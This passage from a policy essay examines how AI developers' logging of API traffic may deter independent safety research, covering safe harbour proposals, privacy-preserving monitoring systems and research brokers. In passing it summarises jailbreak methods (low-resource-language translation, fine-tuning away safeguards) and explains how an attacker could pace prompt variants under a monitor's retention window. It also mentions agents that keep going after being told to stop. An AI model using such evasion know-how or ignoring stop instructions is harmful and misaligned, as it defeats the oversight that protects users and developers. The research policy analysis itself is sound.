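Southen later wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) with 22 other researchers. The paper, which is the fullest account of such cases, reports that Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or justification. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen's posts were public, so Midjourney could have found him without looking at its logs. He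 continued his criticism after the ban, publishing a longer article on the copied images with Marcus in 2024.

Longpre and colleagues also know of cases in which the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended accounts during public interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies meant to stop the research or mistook it for misuse. Their paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

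The cases reported in 2026 are of a different kind. In September, Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described a report in which Anthropic called the people in its five case studies "working scientists" and admitted it could not be certain whether they intended harm. The scientists had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, disguised the purpose of their work, and used Claude for biology rather than studying Claude itself. In October, a security researcher known as log4j said OpenAI had disabled his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after he wrote about taking control of a Samsung television. He denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit vulnerabilities. The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức reported in *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* that, as of 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity it had flagged.

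There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a developer closing an account because its owner was investigating a model's faults. The risk of a mistaken ban is better established. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an audit whose automated accounts were banned so quickly in some countries, including Italy, that the audit could not go ahead. The auditors suspected a faulty proxy service, which had placed some accounts in the wrong country. If the university team lost its account through a similar mistake, its study would still stop, and colleagues might well assume the ban was deliberate.

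### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues made the first full case that developers' terms and enforcement discourage independent research on AI models. They proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments, which they together call a safe harbour.

Under the legal commitment, the company would promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules for reporting flaws. It would waive claims under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and under the part of US copyright law that forbids breaking technical locks. It would also set aside any terms of use that forbid the research. The proposal's supporters consider the legal risk real partly because OpenAI alleged that the New York Times had "hacked" its products.

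Under the technical commitment, companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. They could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts qualify, or give researchers a transparent way to appeal a suspension.

Longpre and colleagues answer the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers by noting that the protection depends on conduct, which the company or a court can judge afterwards, so a researcher who ignores the disclosure rules would lose it. They also want someone other than the company to make the final decision. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith.

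Hundreds of people signed an accompanying open letter. According to the journalist Lucas Mearian, they included professors at MIT and other leading universities, and executives of Hugging Face and Mozilla.

The safe harbour makes being observed less risky for researchers, but it doesn't reduce how much the developer sees. Approving accounts in advance would even tell the developer which ones belong to safety researchers. This would suit a red-teaming group that fears suspension, but not the university team if its main worry is that the developer will learn its findings early.

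Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. In a summary published with the letter, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that OpenAI had read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

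It is unclear how much legal protection OpenAI still offers researchers. In its July 2024 bug bounty rules, OpenAI promised a safe harbour for vulnerability research that followed its guidelines. Its general disclosure policy, published in June 2026, contains no such promise and refers researchers to the bounty's rules. The announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty doesn't mention legal protection either, although the detailed rules may include it.

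Companies can now also adopt a standard text, the *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published it on 20 January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research on its own AI systems, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't name any AI developer that had adopted the text.

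### How small a risk can change a study's subject

Whether a small risk of losing an account deters the university team depends on what else it could study. Let V be the value of the honesty study to the team, V′ the value of the best safer study, L the cost of losing the account, and p the chance that the honesty study leads to that loss. The team does better with the safer study when

p > (V − V′) / L.

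Longpre and colleagues stress that L, the loss from a suspension, can be large because researchers need the same account for other projects. Suppose that losing the account would be as bad for a team as giving up three honesty studies. If the team had nothing else to work on, it should run an honesty study unless the chance of suspension exceeded 33%. If it could run a safer study worth 90% as much, a 3.3% chance would be enough to make it switch.

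These numbers are invented, but they suggest looking for the effect in which subjects researchers choose. A small fear will rarely stop people from doing research, but it can move them between subjects of similar value. Longpre and colleagues report an incentive of this kind, with researchers choosing milder attacks on a model over more offensive or dangerous ones, or studying text where images would be more provocative. A count of papers alone could miss this shift completely.

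### Readers, searchers and writers after 2013

The best evidence that observation changes behaviour comes from studies of government surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. Millions of people learned at about the same time that the agency might be collecting data on what they did online, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after.

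In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. After the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, views fell abruptly by roughly 20–30%, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. The data don't show who stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably drawn extra readers to some of these articles, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal, though that would not easily explain the longer decline.

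Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) used Google's public index of search traffic for 282 terms in 11 countries. People rated how likely each term was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government. Searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by about two points on the 100-point index, a much smaller fall than on Wikipedia, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

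Writers are closer to researchers, because both publish their work. In autumn 2013 PEN America, a writers' association, surveyed more than 500 American writers, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Writers who worry about surveillance may have been more likely to answer, and the survey relied on respondents' own accounts of their motives.

These results apply only partly to researchers using hosted models. A government can prosecute people, while a developer can usually only close an account or sue. A reader who skips an encyclopaedia article loses almost nothing, but a doctoral student who gives up a study may lose a year's work. Both differences suggest that developers would deter researchers less than governments deter readers. But a researcher's account is tied to a name and an institution, and the developer can withdraw something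 the researcher needs, whereas most Wikipedia readers had little to fear in practice.

The biggest difference is that Wikipedia readers could reasonably hope nobody would ever know what they had read, whereas the university team plans to publish its members' names and its prompts in a paper on day 91. The developer can find out sooner from its logs, but it can't learn much that the team meant to keep secret forever. The surveillance studies are therefore a better guide to preliminary work that may never be published, such as trying out a dangerous prompt to see whether a study is worth doing.

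### What AI researchers report

No comparable study of AI researchers seems to exist. The closest evidence is a list of themes that Longpre et al. drew from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues. They report that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people to try something, and that some share sensitive findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed. It includes people who chose to do safety research and leaves out those deterred by the legal risk, the people a study of deterrence most needs to reach.

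*Audit Cards* (2025) reports more formal interviews with people who design, run and report on AI evaluations. The interviewees point out that developers grant access voluntarily and that the time evaluators need conflicts with the commercial pressure to release models quickly. These complaints are about depending on developers, and researchers could have them even if nobody stored their prompts.

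Advocates of legal protection have noticed that there are few examples of chilled research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told a workshop in October 2024 that real-life examples would be very helpful in making the case, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Deb Raji, who has audited AI systems, named a lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still cited Longpre and colleagues for the claim that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

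The shortage of examples is hard to interpret. People who abandon a study seldom write about it, so even a common chilling effect would produce few public examples. But the advocates had a strong reason to collect such stories and could have published them anonymously. They were still asking for examples in late 2024, which is some evidence that severe cases are uncommon.

### Other reasons for caution

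A researcher might avoid criticising a developer for many reasons unrelated to logs. One way to separate these from the effect of being watched is to ask which reasons would remain if the developer could no longer see any research traffic.

Terms of use could deter research even if developers couldn't see it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), which reviews several companies' terms, points out that Anthropic's limits on inferring people's emotions could hinder research on sentiment. Anthropic's ban on deceptive techniques that distort behaviour also creates uncertainty for psychologists, who often deceive participants in experiments. A university's lawyers could reject such a study based on the terms alone, without asking whether the developer would notice. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes similar obstacles to testing health chatbots. Researchers who want to see what patients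 see must automate a web browser, which the terms restrict, so the work is hard to do openly.

A developer can also enforce its terms after reading a critic's published paper, as social media companies have done without inferring anything from the critic's traffic. The best-known example in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) is Meta's suspension of Laura Edelson and others at New York University, who had gathered data on its handling of political advertising in 2020 and 2021.

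Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill would still have a reason to be careful. A developer that disliked the university team's paper could refuse its next application for credits. The university could probably replace a $1,000 grant, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased model, so contracted evaluators have more to lose. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) raises a similar concern about social media, where researchers who fear losing access to a platform's API may be less willing to publish work based on data they collected without it.

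Industry funding and hopes of a job would deter critical research even if every request were encrypted. A doctoral student who wants to work for the developer may soften a paper's conclusions because the developer's staff will read them.

Observation therefore adds less deterrence than the chilling argument may suggest, but it does let a developer act before there is a paper, while the researchers have no public evidence and no journalists asking questions. It also exposes failed attempts and abandoned ideas that the paper would leave out. And it lets an automated system suspend someone before any employee has considered who they are, which is a particular risk for red-teamers because their prompts resemble misuse. OpenAI has acknowledged the problem in cybersecurity, where it wrote that restrictions meant to prevent harm "have historically created friction for good-faith work". It responded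 with a pilot that gives vetted users more access, but the vetting requires researchers to reveal more about themselves.

### Research that moves, and research that appears anyway

Researchers who are afraid of a developer can switch to a model they run themselves. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that most red-teaming research focused on OpenAI's models and on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2. They attribute Llama's popularity partly to researchers being able to test it locally without risking their accounts. But researchers can also examine Llama's internal workings, and the model doesn't change halfway through a study, so its popularity is weak evidence that fear deters research on hosted models.

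When researchers move their work from hosted to open-weight models, how much the public loses depends on the research question. Methods often transfer between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed attack prompts on open-weight models and showed that some also worked on ChatGPT and other hosted models. But if the university team tested Llama instead of the developer's model, it could learn whether Llama hides bugs, while people who use the developer's model to write programs would still not know whether that model hides bugs.

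Researchers have also published damaging findings obtained on the developers' own servers. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Yong and several of Qi's co-authors later helped to write the safe harbour paper, which describes the chilling effect. They may be bolder or better connected than most researchers. Their papers show that observation does not stop critical research altogether, but they are compatible with a smaller effect, such as the shift in subjects in the calculation above.

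It is harder to judge whether the lost work was valuable, because nobody can read it. Some abandoned studies would have been careless or dangerous, and the public benefits when a red-teamer holds back working instructions for a weapon. Losing a study like the university team's would matter, because it concerns a widely used product and endangers nobody, and the developer has less reason than anyone to publish the result.

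### An experiment that could measure the effect

A neutral funder could measure the effect by giving API credits to 320 research teams and assigning them at random to two groups. Teams in one group would use ordinary accounts in their own names. The funder would open accounts for the other group on terms that kept the developer from seeing the teams' names or storing their prompts. Each team would then submit a research plan, and judges who didn't know the team's group would decide whether the plan tested for a fault that would embarrass the developer if published.

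If 45% of the shielded teams and 30% of the others would plan such a study, the experiment would need 160 teams in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The funder could later compare each plan with the resulting paper to see whether teams with ordinary accounts had softened their questions or conclusions.

To find out what the teams feared, the funder could also choose half of each group at random to receive a written safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue them or suspend their accounts. If the promise made teams with ordinary accounts as bold as the shielded ones, fear of reprisal would explain most of the effect. If the shielded teams were still bolder, the teams with ordinary accounts were probably worried about leaked questions or early warning. Comparing all four groups would be less precise, since each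 would contain only 80 teams.

An easier test would be to count critical papers on Fable 5 and on older Claude models before and after Anthropic relaxed its Covered Models rule. The test would be weak because the rule changed little for researchers without zero data retention, who are probably the great majority, and because people publish more about a new model whatever its data terms.

The experiment's main difficulty would be recruitment. If the funder advertised only to safety researchers, the people whom the risk had already driven away would not apply, which is the same flaw as in the conversations that Longpre and colleagues collected. The funder would also have to recruit in neighbouring fields, such as software engineering and psychology. Before telling applicants which kind of account they would get, it would have to ask them about studies they had considered and dropped.

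## Why developers monitor research traffic, and the rules that limit it

Developers say they monitor traffic to catch people who use their models for serious harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons work. They argue that some misuse is visible only across many requests, and that they can't simply exempt researchers because red-teaming prompts resemble misuse. They conclude that they must keep records of the traffic themselves and that their staff must be able to read them. There is a strong case for looking across requests, but a much weaker one for letting the developer's staff read the records. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both offering some customers a way to avoid this.

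### Misuse spread over many requests

In August 2026 OpenAI gave several examples of risks that checking requests one at a time can miss. Attackers may probe a model's safeguards repeatedly or divide their work among several accounts. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools, may continue after its user has told it to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports another example from the company, a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack.

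Anthropic's best example of why it monitors traffic is theft. According to CX Today, some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a thief's requests look ordinary one at a time, so the developer has to notice a change in the account's behaviour. This monitoring also benefits researchers, because someone who stole the university team's key could spend its grant and get its account suspended.

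A simple model shows how weak evidence adds up. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that the attacker sends only requests of a kind that attackers send 1.2 times as often as other customers do. If the requests are independent, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker after n of them are

1.2ⁿ / 100,000.

After one request the odds are about 1 in 83,000, too low to justify any action. The probability rises to about 8% after 50 requests and above 99% after 100. Real requests depend on one another, so the evidence would build up more slowly, but a developer that keeps no record of earlier requests would stay at odds of about 1 in 83,000.

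The argument doesn't establish how long developers need to keep the records. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic called for storage over a "meaningful period of time" without arguing that 30 days was the right length. Suppose monitoring software raises an alert when it finds 200 variants of the same prompt in the stored records. With 30 days of records, an attacker could send six variants a day without triggering an alert, and would need 84 days to try 500. With seven days of records, the attacker could send 28 a day and finish in 18 days. Longer storage slows the attacker down, but it also keeps honest customers' work on file for longer.

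### Research that imitates attacks

Developers are right that they can't always tell a red-teamer from an attacker. OpenAI worries about people who pose as researchers, and Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't be sure whether the scientists in its bioweapons case studies meant harm. An exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse.

However, this justifies less monitoring than developers' default terms allow. It applies to studies that imitate attacks, but the university team's questions about buggy programs don't imitate attacks. It also supports flagging suspicious prompts more than storing prompts that no classifier flags. Storing everything has to be justified by the argument about patterns across requests.

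A developer could also learn who the red-teamers are before they start. Bucknall and colleagues note that external red-teaming normally comes with a safe harbour. The developer could check afterwards that an evaluator stayed within the agreed bounds, but Bucknall and colleagues expect some developers to want that assurance during testing. That is a reasonable request for a jailbreak study, since a team could extract dangerous instructions on the first day, but a check afterwards would be enough for an honesty study.

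### Who needs to keep the records

A developer could detect some patterns without storing any text by scoring each request, adding the score to a running total for the account, and deleting the prompt. In the model above, it needs only the total. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results for customers with ZDR, so it has the data to do this.

Running totals have two serious weaknesses. A score reflects only what the classifier looked for at the time, so a developer that later learns of a new kind of attack can't search deleted text for it. A score also loses the relation between requests. A program that steals passwords may consist of five harmless parts, and software can recognise the whole only if it can read the parts together. These are good reasons for someone to keep the text for a while.

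A developer doesn't need to hold customers' prompts for them to be reviewed. A bank, for example, can keep its own prompts, run the developer's detection software on them, and have its own staff investigate the alerts. According to Help Net Security, many of Anthropic's business customers accepted the need for review and objected only to Anthropic doing it, because rules on legal privilege or drug safety restrict who may see their material, and their own staff already have clearance.

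Having customers review alerts about their own traffic helps against a single rogue employee or an outside threat such as a stolen key, but not when the customer is the attacker. A developer therefore has more reason to read the traffic of a new anonymous account than that of a large bank. A university department falls in between, since it has a public identity and an ethics board but may leave a doctoral student to review alerts about the student's own prompts.

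Leaving the records with customers also makes it harder to spot an attack spread over several organisations. Suppose the attacker in the model sends 100 requests through stolen keys at ten companies, ten from each. A developer that holds all 100 and can connect them would be almost certain that they were an attack. Each company's own records would raise the odds of an attack only about sixfold, to roughly 1 in 16,000. If the companies' software raises no alert, the developer has nothing to connect. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported were spread over many accounts, so the risk is real.

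Anthropic seems to have believed its own argument for the 30-day rule, because it expected to lose business over it. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the company acknowledged customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy, and that the risk to its business would be greater if rivals didn't follow. But it offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention on its Fable models before its replacement system was ready. It evidently judged that it could do without their stored prompts for some months, though it did not extend the offer to the more dangerous Mythos models.

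### The mutual privacy problem in the honesty study

Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something the other wants to hide. For the university team's study, their four sets might contain the following.

| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| P_E, what the team wants to hide | The 400 prompts, the hypothesis, the scoring rules, and the results until day 91 |
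| R_M, what the developer needs from the team | Assurance that the account isn't being misused and that the team handles sensitive material securely |
| P_M, what the developer wants to hide | The weights, training data, safeguards and next-word probabilities |
| R_E, what the team needs from the developer | The exact model version, next-word probabilities, and whether similar programs were in the training data |

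The team's privacy is intact as long as the developer knows nothing the team wants to hide. On an ordinary account, the team loses that privacy with its first request, and by the end of day 21 the developer has all the team's prompts and the model's replies.

In the other direction, P_M ∩ R_E contains the probabilities and the training data. The team could do its study without either, but it would have to use 20 repeats to estimate what the probabilities might show more directly, and without the training data it couldn't rule out that the model had memorised some of the buggy programs.

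The overlap between P_E and R_M is less obvious. The developer needs assurance rather than the prompts themselves. Taken literally, then, the two sets in the table have nothing in common, and the study would have a privacy problem in one direction only. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that owners may have no explicit need to see test questions. But developers usually get this assurance by reading the questions. If they have no other way to get it, the prompts become part of R_M and the two sets overlap.

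The size of the overlap therefore depends partly on engineering. If a system gave the developer only a trustworthy report that an account was harmless, the prompts would no longer be in R_M. Bucknall and colleagues' proposal for arbitrary version labels would similarly let evaluators learn which model they tested without learning how the developer built it. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their 2026 systems for business customers rather than evaluators, but both try to replace the text with a report about it.

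### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. The system looks for patterns across related requests, which OpenAI's staff cannot read. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says the rollout began in September.

When a customer sends a request, automated systems check it together with stored text from earlier requests. If the systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the activity, not the text, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to appeal, or to explain legitimate work, can send OpenAI the relevant material.

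OpenAI described several versions, which differ in where the text is stored and who can open it. Under ZDR with Private Safety Processing, the customer keeps the text on infrastructure it controls. According to OpenAI's documentation as of 6 November 2026, customers must set up that storage themselves and meet further technical requirements. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI itself would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer held.

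Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off, gives the customer less control because OpenAI stores the encrypted text on infrastructure it manages. The clause setting out these terms doesn't specify who holds the encryption keys, and refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper. OpenAI can also impose this version on a customer with ZDR by declaring a model ineligible for ZDR and notifying the customer in writing beforehand.

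OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only to investigate or prevent severe risks, but the clause on Private Retention sets no such condition. OpenAI could therefore begin storing the prompts that a research group with ZDR sends to a new model, even if it didn't suspect the group of anything. OpenAI's staff still couldn't read them.

The category and severity of an alert would reveal little about the university team's work. Its questions about buggy programs would probably set off no alerts, and OpenAI would learn nothing from the absence of one. A jailbreak study would be more exposed, because an alert for repeated attempts to evade safeguards from a known safety laboratory's account would reveal the subject of the study, though not the prompts that worked.

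The limited signal also creates a problem for red-teamers. If OpenAI suspends their account because of it, nobody at the company has read the prompts and seen that they belong to an experiment. To get the account back, the researchers may have to hand over the prompts that the system kept private. They would at least know what OpenAI had seen and could choose which prompts to send.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

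Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026 that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would eventually replace its own storage of business customers' prompts. Customers using Fable or Mythos models still have to retain prompts and replies for 30 days, but they keep them in their own accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They also control the encryption keys, access rules and access logs.

Metz reports that the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which carries out occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer gets an automated alert with details of the conversation and decides how to respond. Anthropic gets an alert too, but not the data behind it. Help Net Security reports that the software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials, and that Anthropic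 hasn't said how long a stretch of traffic the software examines at a time.

Large firms shaped the design of Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and that eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months defining who should hold the data and the keys. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, one bank praises the arrangement because the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection.

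Anthropic planned to release an early version on 23 November 2026. The next day, its page on Covered Models still described a phased rollout. In the meantime, Anthropic was offering temporary zero data retention, which it could change or withdraw. Its live classifiers and usage policy continued to apply to all traffic.

Evaluators with private test sets have good reason to want Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5 at launch because a copy of its questions would be kept for 30 days. With these safeguards, that copy would be stored in ARC Prize's own cloud account, where it would be about as safe as the original question file. The questions would still pass through the servers that run the model, as they do with ZDR.

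The two companies' arrangements compare as follows, with the date of the description in each case.

| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | What the developer's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing (6 Nov 2026) | Storage the customer controls | Category and severity of alerts |
| OpenAI storage with customer-held keys (in development, 19 Aug 2026) | OpenAI's servers | Category and severity of alerts |
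| OpenAI, Private Retention (6 Nov 2026) | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | No text, unless the law requires review |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention (6 Nov 2026) | OpenAI's servers, for flagged text | The flagged text |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (24 Nov 2026) | The customer's cloud account | An alert without the text |

### What the software still reads

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a critical review that appeared before OpenAI's white paper, points out that a company can hide text from its employees while its systems can still read it. The company's own software has to decrypt and read the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. The review also found that neither company had published its criteria for judging activity unsafe or an independent audit of its design.

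This matters to researchers because whoever writes the software decides what it reports. The developer learns nothing about the university team from a category for cyberattacks, but a category for "tests of the model's honesty" would give it early warning of such tests without access to the prompts. There is no sign that either company has created such a category, and their business customers would have reason to object if software in the customers' own storage reported on anything but misuse. Still, a customer who approved the software in November would need to know what each later update changed.

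In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption and similar techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access to the data. Tetali also lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the challenges for such systems.

A customer that keeps the records may also face demands for them. A court could order the university to produce its team's prompts. The review considers a lawsuit against the AI company in which someone seeks logs held by its customers, and notes that neither company has said what would happen.

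### Whether a university team could use either system

Neither company names universities among its intended customers, and the published conditions make it unlikely that a small team would qualify. OpenAI offers ZDR with Private Safety Processing only to customers it has approved for ZDR, who apply through its sales team. The university would then have to set up and run the storage, which is routine for a bank but a substantial burden for a team whose whole budget is a $1,000 grant. OpenAI doesn't exclude universities, though, and one with a central contract could perhaps set up the storage once for all its researchers.

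Anthropic's conditions are stricter. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks organisations to fill in a form so the company can confirm their eligibility, and warns that completing it doesn't guarantee access. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reports that the June retention rule still applied in September to customers without enterprise contracts. The university team uses an ordinary account, so Anthropic would keep its prompts for at least 30 days if the team tested a Fable model.

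Temporary ZDR is an even worse fit because it covers only internal business applications. A study that the team intends to publish is not internal, and it is not business in the ordinary sense. Anthropic considers requests individually and might still accept a university, but the researchers would have to explain to the company they are studying why they want their prompts kept from it.

Money seems to be a minor obstacle by comparison. Anthropic has said that it won't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and storing 8,000 short conversations costs almost nothing. Both companies built their systems in response to banks, hospitals and law firms, which could refuse to buy the models. Academic researchers have much less commercial leverage, because a developer loses little if they go elsewhere.

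### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, among other duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

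Under the safety chapter, signatories should give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. Signatories may access, store and analyse the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and they must not train on the inputs or outputs of the test runs without the evaluators' express permission.

The ban on training addresses contamination, and it is stricter than a default setting that a customer can switch off by accident. But the Code lets the developer store and read the evaluators' results. If a team finds that a model helps people build biological weapons, the developer may study the result before it is published and start fixing the model. The Code would not let the developer use the result to prepare a public rebuttal, because a rebuttal would not reduce the risk.

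The university team falls partly outside these rules. The protections are for evaluators to whom a signatory has given access under the Code, and the team bought access like any other customer. Its research topic might not qualify either. The Code names four systemic risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model that conceals its own mistakes could be relevant to loss of control, but a developer could reasonably classify the finding as an ordinary product fault.

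The Code also gives the evaluators it covers some protection when they publish. A signatory may not retaliate against them for their tests or findings if they meet certain conditions, such as following the signatory's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days (six weeks) after the signatory learns of the findings, except in rare cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. If the university team had this protection and wanted to be sure of publishing on day 91, it would have to report its findings by day 49.

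Rules like these may strengthen the bargaining position of evaluators, who currently depend on developers' consent. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written requirement could give evaluators too much power and force developers to grant access that endangers the security of their models. The Code reduces that danger by letting developers publish criteria for choosing evaluators and set security conditions for the more sensitive versions of a model.

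Industry guidance has given close attention to protecting developers' secrets. The Frontier Model Forum advises that assessors receive only the minimum information necessary, and it would be just as sensible for developers to receive only the minimum about an assessor's work. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for editorial control and unconditional payment, but a developer could grant both and still read every prompt.

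### Who can check

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, as Bucknall and colleagues note, appoint independent experts to do so. But the Code is voluntary, and the fines are for breaches of the Act. Evaluating the model also wouldn't show who had opened an evaluator's results. To find that out, the Commission would need the developer's access logs and a reason to ask for them.

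Evaluators cannot find out for themselves whether a developer has broken the rules. If a developer broke the Code by training on their test runs, the evaluators might notice an unexplained rise in the next model's score. If an employee read their results for a forbidden purpose, the evaluators would probably never know unless the employee or a court case revealed it.

Customer-held storage, as in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, improves on this in one respect, because the customer's own audit logs show when the scanning software opened the files and whether anything else did. A university that had the system could compare the log with the expected scans and ask about any other access. But the log covers only the stored copy. Proof of whether the developer made another copy while the model was answering would have to come from the hardware that runs the model.

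## Brokers that stand between researcher and developer

The university team has little chance of keeping its study confidential on its own. It has an ordinary account, a $1,000 grant and nobody to negotiate for it. A broker that obtained access from developers could represent many such teams. The broker would need contracts, accounts and staff, but no new technology.

### What a broker could negotiate

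Suppose a broker represents 40 teams, each with a study the size of the university team's. Their 320,000 requests would cost about $40,000 at 12.5 cents each. No developer would change its terms for that much revenue. But the broker can screen the teams, so that the developer vets one organisation instead of 40 and has one contact when something goes wrong.

In return, the broker could ask for zero data retention (ZDR), which the team is unlikely to get on its own. It could ask for a safe harbour that covers every approved study, a warning before any suspension, and an identifier for each version of the model. It could also ask the developer to promise not to work out which team sent a request. Agreements on medical data often include a similar promise by researchers not to try to identify patients.

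The developer could still refuse. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, found the same limit in the work of OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets outsiders analyse a company's data without seeing it. In one trial, the French video site Dailymotion gave researchers mock data for developing their code, then reviewed their proposal and let the code run on its real records. In every deployment Beers and Toner describe, the owner could approve or deny each question. They want the law to make owners comply with important research, and they cite a proposed US act that would open social media companies' internal data to researchers vetted by the National Science Foundation. Without such a law, a broker has to persuade developers to allow the research.

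### Shared accounts and log custody

The broker would send all 40 teams' requests through its own accounts, so the developer would see the broker's account name, billing records and network address instead of the teams'. It could also shuffle the requests and send them at a steady rate to hide when a particular study began and ended. The developer would have to agree to this beforehand, because its monitoring software might flag an account with many unnamed users as unauthorised resale of access.

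The broker would also hold the logs of the teams' traffic and decide who could open them. This helps only if the developer keeps no logs of its own, so the account would need ZDR. OpenAI and Anthropic already let some business customers store the logs themselves, and a broker could apply for the same arrangement for teams too small to qualify.

### When the developer raises an alert

Suppose another of the 40 teams is testing whether a model will write programs that break into computers. The team first submits a protocol for the broker to approve. The protocol allows up to 5,000 requests over four weeks, for attacks on practice machines the team owns. It doesn't list the prompts, because red-teamers choose each prompt after seeing the previous reply.

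In the second week, the developer's classifier flags 60 of the team's requests within an hour. The developer sends the broker an alert with the number and time of each request, the suspected kind of misuse and its severity. A broker employee finds the requests in the logs, sees which team sent them and compares them with the protocol. If the requests concern only the practice machines, the employee tells the developer the same day, without naming the team, that they belong to an approved study and stay within its limits. If a prompt names a real company's server, the broker stops the team's requests, tells the developer it has done so and asks the team to explain.

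A developer that doubts the reply can appeal to a reviewer both sides accepted when they signed the contract. The reviewer reads the flagged requests and decides within, say, two working days, while the team's requests stay on hold. A researcher stopped by the broker can appeal to the same reviewer.

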